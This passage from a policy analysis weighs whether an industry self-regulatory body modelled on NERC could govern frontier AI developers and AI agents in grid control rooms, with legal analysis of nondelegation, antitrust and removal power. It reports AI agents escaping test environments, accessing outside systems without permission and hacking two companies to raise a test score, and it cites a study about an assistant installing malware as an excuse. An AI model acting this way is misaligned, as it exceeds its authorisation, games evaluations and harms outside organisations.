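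The bill follows section 215 more closely than any of the AI proposals, because it would bind the companies and public bodies that run the infrastructure. If Congress extended it to AI, the organisation could decide how much an agent at a treatment plant could change the chlorine dose without asking anyone. But the bill concerns cybersecurity, and an agent that used valid access to add too much chlorine would not necessarily break a security rule.

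Covino cited an earlier version of the bill, identified as H.R. 7922 in LegiPlex's *US Congress House Bill HB2594*, as evidence that self-regulation could win support from both Republicans and industry. Such support has not yet been enough to pass the current version, H.R. 2594, which was still before two House committees in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2594*. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

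Grid companies also waited years for Congress to pass legislation that most of them supported. The water bill is much narrower than a law on AI autonomy across all infrastructure would be, so its slow progress is a bad sign for the broader law.

### A voluntary review, then a run of incidents

The federal government's own measures in 2026 were mostly voluntary. In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit frontier models for government assessment up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order rules out requiring a licence to develop a model. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) notes that developers face no legal penalty for ignoring the review, which relies mainly on their concern for their reputations.

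Over the following months, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed outside systems without permission. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar accidents during testing. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the government learned of the breach only in September and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor.

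These incidents are a warning for control rooms, since the agents took actions that nobody had authorised. They happened during testing, so a regulator that examined models only shortly before release could have acted too late to prevent them. Thomas's rules for internal models would address this problem better, and Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on the risks of models they use internally.

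### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from entering other systems in unintended ways;
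- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord created no new legal duties but mentioned that laws or regulations might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

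Like the grid's voluntary rules, the accord carries no penalties. As written, it is stricter in one respect, because companies are expected to correct the problems an outside auditor finds. The regional councils' audits did not require utilities to do this.

In other ways the AI companies start from a weaker position. The grid's voluntary rules covered what operators should do. The accord describes who should check a company's controls but sets no comparable limit for a model. After an accident, investigators could check whether a company had an auditor and a board committee, but they would have no operating rules to judge it by.

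AI developers also already compete for customers and investors and, unlike the old utility monopolies, have no captive customers to pay for their precautions. The accord may therefore come under strain much sooner than the grid's voluntary rules did. It also covers only its signatories, which leaves out Chinese developers such as Moonshot, whose latest model rivals American ones.

The accord's most relevant promise for critical infrastructure is that models will not hack into other systems. That promise would not cover what an agent may do with access that a utility has deliberately given it. The utility did not sign the accord, and it could let the agent reroute power across a whole region without breaking the accord's terms.

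### Clayton's task force and the bills in Congress

On 4 October Trump appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force that would coordinate federal work on AI. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Bessent is also a member, so the idea of a FINRA-style regulator may still have an advocate there.

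Trump said that the task force would consult critical infrastructure providers as well as AI companies and the public, so utilities could raise the question of authority in control rooms. But the announcement described a coordinating group that reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, with no power of its own to set standards for utilities.

By late October the task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The framework, again a rule for developers, would require companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models.

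In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft bill under which CAISI would license private auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one to judge whether their precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the draft did not seem to require companies to follow the auditor's recommendations.

*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, text dated 22 July) also relies on licensed private auditors. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A blackout caused by AI might meet the first test but not the second, because much of its cost could be lost business rather than damaged property. In either case, the auditor would examine the developer's precautions, not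 the utility's decision to rely on an agent.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. The bill would make a voluntary review compulsory but would not create an industry body like NERC. As with the water bill, supporters will have to reintroduce any of these measures that do not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

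## Do the conditions that support self-regulation on the grid hold for AI?

Macey and colleagues draw three conditions that make self-regulation workable from the academic literature: the industry knows more than the government does, its members have reason to police one another, and either their interests match the public's or somebody can hold them to account. A fourth condition, that people can measure failure, needs separate treatment because AI and the grid differ so much on it.

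| Condition | What goes wrong without it | Utilities in NERC's early decades |
|---|---|---|
| Industry knows more than government | Industry drafting has no advantage over direct regulation | Utilities' engineers ran the networks and held the data |
| Companies have reason to police one another | Each gains by cutting corners while the others behave | A neighbour's error could black them out |
| Private interests match the public's | The industry writes rules for its own benefit | Customers paid for reliability, and knew whom to blame for a blackout |
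| People can measure failure | Nobody can tell whether the rules work | Frequency, voltage and line loadings had known limits |

Macey and colleagues think the first three conditions have since weakened on the grid itself. Independent companies produced 46.9% of US electricity in 2022, and the large utilities often see newcomers as a threat. NERC's early decades are therefore the better comparison for AI. Whether the conditions hold for AI also differs between frontier model developers and infrastructure operators that use AI.

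### Who has the expertise?

Frontier developers probably meet the first condition better than utilities did. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the people able to test advanced models increasingly work for private companies. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay civil servants. FERC also struggles to match what the electricity industry pays engineers, though its problem is milder.

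This knowledge helps the public only if the companies share it. For each release, the developer decides which outside evaluators may see the model under a non-disclosure agreement. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Developers can also know how to build a model without knowing how safe it is. According to Nguyen and colleagues, no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

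A utility's engineers know which of their lines will overload first, but an AI developer knows more about how its model responds to unusual instructions. A body made up only of utilities would have half the necessary knowledge. NERC has had this problem before. Its members understood conventional power plants well, but Macey and colleagues say its frequency rules did not account for the different technical challenges of inverters.

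### What could replace the shared network?

Sergel defends self-regulation by arguing that every owner of grid equipment has an interest in its neighbours' reliability. This argument depends on the physical connection between utilities. A neighbour's mistake may affect a utility within minutes, and the utility cannot easily avoid the effects. In NERC's early decades, a utility could not profit from a neighbour's mistake either, because each had a monopoly in its own territory.

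Frontier developers do not share a network as grid operators do. Their models can run in separate data centres, and a fault in one company's model does not make a rival's model fail. Still, one developer's error can harm other companies directly. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

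This resembles a blackout caused by a neighbouring utility, except that the damage did not cascade from one company to the next. A utility that loses power because of its neighbour can also vote on the next NERC standard, whereas Hugging Face, which hosts other companies' models, would probably have no vote in a body limited to frontier developers.

#### Shared reputation

A careless developer might still hurt its rivals by damaging the reputation of AI as a whole. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether one assistant's misconduct lowers people's opinion of others like it. About 720 people read a story about an office assistant, either a person or a chatbot. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Readers of that version thought worse of similar assistants in general, whether human or AI.

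In a second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and readers rated AIs and humans in general. The misbehaving AI lowered their opinion of AIs, but the misbehaving person did not lower their opinion of humans. The experiments measured attitudes just after people read a fictional story, so they do not show that customers would leave a careful developer because of a careless one.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear plant owners concluded that they were "hostages of each other", because one more accident could ruin them all. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades their operators and relies mostly on peer pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls the result unusually effective. INPO once got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by passing damaging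 information to the federal nuclear regulator. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) also credits industry groups with a key role in making nuclear power and aviation safer.

An industry can therefore police itself without sharing a physical network. But the nuclear companies began policing themselves only after a serious accident, and they were backed by a government regulator that could revoke a licence. They also did not compete for customers as AI developers do. An accident at one AI developer could hurt all of them, but it could also send that developer's customers to its rivals.

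Trout points out that a shared reputation encourages free-riding. Suppose an accident would cost five developers $10 billion each in lost business. One of them can save $200 million by skipping some tests, which raises the chance of an accident by one percentage point. This adds only $100 million to its own expected loss, so it gains by skipping the tests. It also adds $400 million to the combined expected losses of the other four. They have a good reason to police the first developer, but each of them has the same incentive to skip tests.

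#### The threat of regulation

Utilities founded NERC partly to prevent legislation. After the 1965 blackout, a bill proposed in 1967 would have given the Federal Power Commission authority over reliability. The utilities opposed it and offered their own council instead, and twelve regional organisations signed the founding agreement in June 1968. Trout cites research arguing that a constant threat of tighter regulation also keeps nuclear self-regulation working.

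AI developers face a real but erratic threat of government intervention. The Trump administration publicly resists regulation, although Axios reports that officials privately admit a fully hands-off approach is untenable. The administration's curbs on Anthropic and then OpenAI in the summer of 2026 ended after informal negotiations. Developers could reasonably conclude that a rival's model might lead to restrictions on them too, but they could hardly predict what would trigger or end those restrictions.

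Congress has been slower. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework in October that looks to the federal government to test AI (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). But none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A developer that expects Congress to keep delaying has less reason to discipline its rivals.

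#### Liability

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent its own accidents, but a reason to prevent other companies' accidents only if it has to help pay for them. In 1975, the US Congress required every nuclear plant operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant. According to Trout, the operators still formed no effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident four years later. They would have had to pay only after an accident, and an accident probably seemed unlikely.

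Under the industry's later arrangement, plant owners jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums, so a badly run plant can cost its owner more before anything goes wrong. Trout, whose employer insures AI but did not fund the research, recommends a similar insurance requirement for frontier developers. Insurance could not cover the worst cases, however. Trout puts the limit of commercial cover at about $20 billion, whereas the 2021 Texas storm cost at least $80 billion.

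Reputation, regulation and liability together give developers some reason to police one another. All three are weaker incentives than the physical connections between utilities on the grid, because a developer can hope that no accident happens, that Congress never acts, or that a competitor suffers most of the damage.

#### The network still binds the operators

Grid companies that use AI are different because they still share the network. If a utility's agent overloads a line, power shifts onto its neighbours' lines, just as it would after a person's mistake. Every utility therefore has a direct interest in how much authority its neighbours give their agents.

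The argument does not extend to all infrastructure. If an AI agent at a water plant adds too much chlorine, it harms that plant's customers but usually not those in the next town. Water plants might still fail together if they used the same AI model. Better Markets (2026), which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warns of this danger among banks, which could react alike and amplify a shock if they relied on a few dominant models. But a shared supplier gives operators less reason to police one another than a shared network does. A water plant cannot protect itself from a faulty update by inspecting another plant, so it would do better to watch the supplier.

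### Do the companies want what the public wants?

Frontier developers and the public both want to avoid a catastrophe, but they may disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to prevent one. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, saying that competition prevented any lab from slowing down alone. OpenAI paused some of its model training after its agents hacked the two companies, which shows that a developer can put safety first for a time. But the pause was voluntary and came after the damage, and no rule required OpenAI's rivals to do the same.

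When interests diverge, self-regulation needs outside accountability. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that voluntary commitments bind only the companies that sign them, and that a trusted outside body must verify what those companies report. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts that a self-regulatory body could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies go further and want the government, not the companies, to set the standards. NERC's structure would not satisfy them, because industry experts draft its standards.

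For infrastructure operators, whether these conditions hold depends partly on how they earn their money. A regulated utility can usually charge its customers for the staff who supervise an AI agent. An independent generator that replaces those staff keeps the savings, while its neighbours bear part of the risk.

Blame is also harder to assign than it was in 1968. Macey and colleagues write that gas companies, generators, utilities and public agencies blamed one another after the Texas blackout. An accident involving AI would add the software vendor and the model's developer. Section 215 limits the confusion by making the registered entity answerable for violations, whatever software it uses. According to Better Markets, banks have no equivalent rulebook for their newest AI systems because federal guidance on managing model risk excludes generative AI and AI agents.

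### Can anyone measure safe autonomy?

A system operator can see within seconds that frequency has fallen below 60 hertz. Nobody has a comparable measure of a frontier model's safety. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of testing such models. Models soon reach the top scores on each benchmark, and test results often omit their margin of error. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) adds that experts disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about the goals of a clinical trial or the standards for a safe aircraft.

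If a regulator certified developers' processes, as Nguyen and colleagues propose, a developer could follow every approved procedure and still release a dangerous model. Without a good test, the regulator might not find out in time, even if it stated openly that early results were provisional.

If a utility permits an AI agent in its control room to shift up to 100 megawatts, the utility can easily check its logs to see whether the agent ever shifted more, and its instruments to see whether any line exceeded its limit. Deciding whether the agent should have had that permission is much harder, because the answer depends on how the agent behaves in rare emergencies.

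Suppose a control room has ten serious disturbances a year, and a regulator wants 95% confidence that an agent mishandles fewer than one in 100. The agent would have to handle about 300 in a row without a mistake, which would take 30 years. Thirty control rooms using the same agent could build up that record in one year if their disturbances were comparable and nobody changed the agent in the meantime. Simulations could shorten the wait, though only for the emergencies that engineers think to simulate.

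The calculation suggests that operators have a practical reason to cooperate, since no single utility could gather enough evidence to justify giving an agent much authority, but an industry body could pool the records. Frequent updates to the agent would undermine the pooled evidence, because a regulator could not assume that a new version would behave like the old one.

### Could the largest companies take over?

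A self-regulatory body may serve its biggest members instead of the public, and this danger looks greater for frontier AI than for stockbroking. In *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article, Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy points out that FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory body, oversees more than 3,200 firms, while an AI body might start with only a handful. Hoefer would not let members decide which companies the rules cover, and would end the body's mandate after five years unless Congress renewed it.

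Thomas answers the objection by proposing a board with an independent majority. Candidates for the independent seats would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and the government supervisor could veto them. Thomas also expects rivalry between developers to help, because each rule burdens some of them more than others, so at least one company should usually want the body to enforce it.

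These safeguards would work better against one dominant company than against an agreement among all the companies. Rivals might disagree about a particular test yet all favour rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. A supervisor with only a veto could block such rules but could not create a strict rule that the members had declined to write, so Thomas would also let the supervisor impose its own.

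The record of existing bodies suggests some caution about independent directors. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, but critics cited by Macey and colleagues argue that people with strong industry connections dominate its board. NERC's board is legally independent, but the industry elects it and many of its members come from the industry. Nguyen and colleagues also worry about funding. They compare developers that fund their own evaluators to banks that paid for their credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe.

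Infrastructure operators would bring the grid's existing imbalance in voting power with them. Macey and colleagues estimate that utilities have at least three times as much voting power in NERC as independent generators. Large utilities could use that power to pass an AI standard that suited companies with big control rooms. For example, it might require two certified operators to watch each agent at all times, which could make AI too expensive for a small competitor without making the grid much safer.

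### Can industry rules keep up?

If a developer released four models in seven weeks, a body that wrote a new rule for each model could not keep up. At that pace, the developer would release about 20 models in the eight months that NERC needed to write its first data centre standards, and more than 50 in the 21.7 months that an average standard took in 2010.

However, a good rule can remain useful through many generations of models. NERC's vegetation standard, for example, does not need rewriting as trees grow, because the minimum clearance stays the same. A rule for developers could likewise require a test for biological risk before every release, while technical staff updated the test as often as necessary. But experts agree least about the test, which is the most important part of the rule.

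Industry also needs a reason to write rules quickly. Thomas expects a self-regulatory body under no pressure to write one set of rules and then stop, which is another argument for letting the supervisor step in after a deadline.

Closer supervision can slow self-regulation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how Congress gave the SEC more control over stockbrokers' self-regulatory bodies in 1975, after their performance had fallen short. It warns that each added approval or appeal brings back some of the delay that self-regulation was meant to avoid. A body for frontier AI developers would need both fast decisions and strong safeguards against capture, but those safeguards make the problem of speed worse.

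The pace of model releases matters less in a control room. How much power a line can safely carry depends on the line, so a limit on what an agent may do to it need not change with each new model. A utility can also keep using an older version while somebody reviews the new one, if its contract with the vendor allows it.

### Foreign and open-weight models

An American self-regulatory body could not make a Chinese developer join, and an American developer may resist rules that its foreign competitors can ignore. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Treasury's argument that the United States cannot pause because China will not. NERC works across the Canadian border because both countries share a network and chose to recognise the same body, but the United States and China have no such arrangement for AI.

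Thomas would place the duty on companies subject to American law. Cloud providers and resellers could offer a foreign model only if the body had certified the American version. Open-weight models would have to be on the supervisor's register. Thomas concedes that this would work better on businesses than on individuals, who could still find ways to use a banned model. In the long run, Thomas favours Google's suggestion that each country test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals.

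This reply would answer the objection for most commercial use in the United States, but not for a criminal who downloads a model or for a race between governments. The objection therefore remains serious for a body that regulates model releases.

This argument is much weaker against a body that regulates AI autonomy in infrastructure. A power plant in Ohio cannot move abroad to avoid a rule, and its owner must obey the same limits whether its agent runs on an American model or a Chinese one. An open-weight model might be easier to supervise, because a utility that runs it on its own servers can keep the exact version that reviewers tested. The model could still contain hidden weaknesses, which is a good reason to limit its authority and possibly a reason to exclude it.

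### Frontier developers

Frontier developers have the expertise that self-regulation requires, but so far they have only modest reasons to police one another and no agreed measure of failure. They would need a stronger supervisor than FERC, one with guaranteed access to their models and the power to write rules when the developers don't. The nuclear industry's experience suggests that the incentive to self-police might grow after a serious accident, but that is too late if the accident is irreversible. Before relying on a body run by the developers, a government should look for evidence that it will act against its own members. Action against a member, such as INPO took in the nuclear industry, would be much stronger evidence than another joint statement of principles.

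### Operators of infrastructure

The conditions hold better for grid companies that use AI. These companies have a reason to police one another's agents because they share a network, they already answer to a regulator, and they can measure much of what an agent does. They would still need the developers' knowledge and a way to judge how agents behave in rare emergencies.

The case for self-regulation is weaker for water plants, banks and other operators that do not depend on one another as grid operators do. The Cato Institute proposes several specialised bodies for testing AI models, each under the federal agency that already oversees the relevant field. That design might work better for decisions about AI autonomy than a single body for all infrastructure, because each agency could rely on self-regulation only where companies in its field had good reason to police one another.

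## Can a private body lawfully hold this power?

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help regulate an American industry only if a federal agency stays in charge of it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces this limit to the separation of powers, and adds that unsupervised private power can violate the constitutional right to due process. Courts ask whether the private body functions "subordinately" to an agency with "authority and surveillance" over it. They disagree about how much control the agency must have, which matters for NERC because FERC can reject a standard but cannot rewrite it.

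### From coal prices to telephone charges

In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their miners negotiate wages and hours that bound smaller producers. The Court objected that the law let companies regulate their competitors. Congress then passed a new law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could "approve, disapprove, or modify". The Court upheld that arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

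The Court returned to the doctrine in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private non-profit to work out how much telephone companies must pay into a fund for affordable service. The Court found the non-profit subordinate because the FCC appoints its board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the final charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures, but the Court answered that the agency's approval is enough, "regardless of how freely given".

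That answer helps NERC, since FERC rarely changes a penalty NERC imposes. But the Court also noted that the non-profit made no policy and only did arithmetic. NERC's standards involve judgements about risk and cost, so a challenger could argue that NERC needs closer supervision.

### The fight over horse racing

The most relevant recent cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private corporation that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view.

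In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this unconstitutional. In a passage quoted in *The Fifth Circuit's Holding in National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association* (2025), the court reasoned that an agency is not really in charge if it cannot write or change the rules or question the policy behind them. Congress responded by letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, a power modelled on the SEC's over FINRA. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, both accept that this fixed the problem with the rules.

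The two courts disagree about enforcement. Judge Duncan (2026), writing for the Fifth Circuit in June, found in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the authority could investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could review a fine afterwards, but the fine took effect at once unless an official suspended it. An owner who settled might never reach the FTC. Duncan compared this to letting private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the tickets later.

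The Sixth Circuit had upheld the same law in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), the court concluded that the authority does not have the final say over either rules or enforcement, because the FTC could, for example, make a rule requiring the authority to get permission before each enforcement action. Duncan replied that an agency cannot use a rule to rewrite the division of powers in a statute. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in, and their petitions were still pending on 8 September 2026.

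FINRA's legal position is less settled than its long history suggests. Several appeals courts have upheld the arrangement since the 1950s, but Duncan reads those decisions as covering FINRA's rules, not its enforcement. The Cato Institute cites a more recent case, *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, in which the appeals court in Washington, D.C., found at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

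### Would NERC pass?

None of these decisions ruled on NERC, and writers who raise the doctrine in the AI debate mainly use FINRA as their example. NERC's chances therefore have to be judged by comparing FERC's powers with those of the other supervisors.

| | FTC over the horse-racing authority | SEC over FINRA | FERC over NERC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agency reject a rule on policy grounds? | Yes, since the amendment | Yes | Yes |
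| Can it rewrite a rule? | Yes, since the amendment | Yes | No, but it can order a change |
| Can it bring its own enforcement action? | No, according to the Fifth Circuit | Yes | Yes |
| Can the private body sue violators in court? | Yes | No | No |

NERC's most obvious weakness is that FERC cannot rewrite its standards. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit called the SEC's power to change FINRA's rules the "key distinction" between that system and horseracing regulation, where the FTC could only recommend changes. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated a supervisor must be able to edit the rules. A utility based in Texas could bring a challenge in the Fifth Circuit, because the Federal Power Act lets a utility appeal a FERC order in its home circuit.

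NERC would still have a good defence. In 2022 the FTC had to accept policies it disliked, whereas FERC decides whether a standard is in the public interest and does not have to presume that NERC is right. FERC's directives to NERC are also binding orders, not recommendations. No standard takes effect without FERC's approval, which is the feature the Supreme Court stressed in *Consumers' Research*.

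NERC's enforcement also looks legally safer than the horse-racing authority's. In the earlier example of a misrated line, the $170,000 penalty would take effect only after FERC had 30 days to step in, even if the utility had settled. The weak point is the start of a case. Regional entities choose whom to audit and investigate without asking FERC, and the Fifth Circuit treats investigation as part of enforcement. FERC's refusals to see fewer of NERC's minor cases may therefore have legal as well as practical value.

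Courts would probably uphold NERC's authority, though that is less certain in the Fifth Circuit. If a court ruled against NERC because FERC cannot rewrite its standards, Congress could add one sentence to section 215 giving FERC that power, as it did for the FTC in horse racing.

### Would an AI body pass?

Thomas's proposal to let the supervisor impose its own rule would largely answer the objection about rules. But Thomas would limit the subjects that the supervisor's edits could cover, and those limits need care. The Fifth Circuit accepted the FTC's new power partly because it extended to all the purposes of the statute. If an AI supervisor could correct only procedural faults, the original defect would return.

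The body's membership could also create a legal problem. If a handful of large developers wrote the rules for a start-up, they would be much like the coal producers of 1936. The Fifth Circuit rejected a similar complaint about horse racing, but the trial court in that case had found no proof that the directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. Developers' representatives on an AI board plainly would have such an interest, so there is a legal as well as a political reason for Thomas's independent majority.

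#### Who may block a release?

Enforcement is the harder problem. Thomas would let the supervisor enforce the rules alongside the private body, which would handle lighter sanctions such as extra testing. The Cato Institute would keep more of the power with the government. Private bodies could write tests and carry out audits, but an order that fined a developer, forced it to disclose information or suspended a model would have to come from an agency, or take effect only after prompt review by one.

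Delay does more harm with frontier models than with grid penalties. If the agency takes 30 days to confirm a private body's decision to block a release, a block that takes effect immediately makes a safe model a month late, while one that waits for confirmation could leave a dangerous model public for that month. The Cato Institute suggests that Congress set deadlines for review and decide in advance whether a developer may release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal. A statute could also have the agency itself issue an emergency block on the body's advice, which fits the case law better than either alternative.

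A body that approved AI autonomy in control rooms could take its time, because a utility whose agent lacked approval would normally keep its human operators in charge, as it does now. The rule for remedial action schemes already lets a reliability coordinator, which may be a private grid operator such as PJM, refuse a scheme without needing a ruling from FERC. Refusals of AI agents could be far more frequent and would affect how a utility runs its control room, so letting the utility appeal each refusal to FERC would make the arrangement easier to defend.

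#### The objection that editing cannot answer

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for limits on government, objects to the whole model. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) bases the objection on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires people who exercise significant federal authority to be appointed in a prescribed way, usually by the president with the Senate's consent. Morgan argues that FINRA's examiners and rule-writers exercise such authority without such an appointment, so FINRA is unconstitutional and an AI regulator modeled on it would be too. The foundation has made the same argument against FINRA in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

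Letting the supervisor edit the private body's rules would not answer the Appointments Clause objection, which concerns who holds the office, not who makes the final decision. If courts accepted that objection, NERC would be in danger too. But the Fifth Circuit, which has been receptive to other such challenges, rejected a version of it in the horse-racing case. The court applied a test from a 1995 decision about Amtrak, the passenger railway, under which the clause covers a corporation's directors only if the government created the corporation, did so for public purposes, and keeps permanent power to appoint most of them. The court found that the horse-racing authority did not meet that test.

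Government control of the board helped the telephone non-profit qualify as subordinate. But if the government had permanent power to appoint a majority of an AI body's board, the body could become part of the government, and the Appointments Clause would then apply. A privately chosen board avoids that risk but makes strong agency control over rules and penalties more important.

### A supervisor the president can dismiss

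On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may remove FTC commissioners at will, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had protected them. Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026) treats the decision as ending the same protection at FERC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is more cautious because the Court ruled only on the FTC, but it says FERC's similar protection is now on "precarious legal footing". FERC issues binding rules and penalises private companies, and the Court said the president must control these kinds of power.

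A president who disliked a reliability standard could therefore threaten to dismiss the commissioners who were about to approve it. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve in a companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, because of the Fed's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not share.

Under NERC's structure, a president who controlled FERC could block standards or order new ones, but industry experts would still write the text. If FERC could rewrite standards, the president could influence the wording too. Giving FERC that power would make the private body easier to defend in court, but also easier to politicise. Thomas relies on the body's own board for independence. Its members would serve terms longer than four years, and only the board could remove them. That protection would be in doubt if a court decided the body was really part of the government.

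Congress still has some ways to make FERC's oversight more stable. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners for any decision, or more than a bare majority of votes. FERC already needs three commissioners to act. Stricter requirements would make abrupt changes harder, but they could also stop FERC from approving an urgent rule.

### Why competitors need legal cover

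Antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not a complete defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. Developers run a fairly small legal risk if they share a method for testing models, because customers lose little. Agreeing to release models more slowly is riskier because it limits what customers can buy.

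Section 215 contains no antitrust exemption. Utilities get most of their antitrust protection from FERC's approval of the standards, because a company that follows an approved standard is obeying federal law rather than a private agreement. NERC's antitrust guidelines also bar participants in its meetings from discussing matters such as prices, dividing up customers or shutting out competitors.

That difference would matter for AI agents. If the thirty utilities in the earlier example agreed to stop buying from their vendor until it promised to notify them of every model update, the vendor could sue them for an illegal boycott. They would have a much stronger defence if a FERC-approved standard required each utility to obtain such notice.

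Frontier developers have no equivalent process, and a lawsuit is now testing their legal position. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their allegation that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They allege that most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed. They also cite a July statement by senior employees about the pressure not to slow down alone.

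The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not agree privately to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They will have to prove that an agreement existed, and public replies to an essay are weaker evidence of one than a signed contract or a secret meeting.

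Even a weak case could discourage developers from discussing safety limits. Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. The White House accord, signed eleven days after the lawsuit began, commits companies to meet and develop standards, but a president's encouragement does not by itself exempt them from antitrust law.

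Thomas wants Congress to write an antitrust exception for safety coordination into the statute creating the body. Until then, Thomas suggests, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with antitrust protection. That could let developers start writing common tests within months, though only a statute could compel a reluctant developer to join.

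## What would a body that approves AI autonomy have to do?

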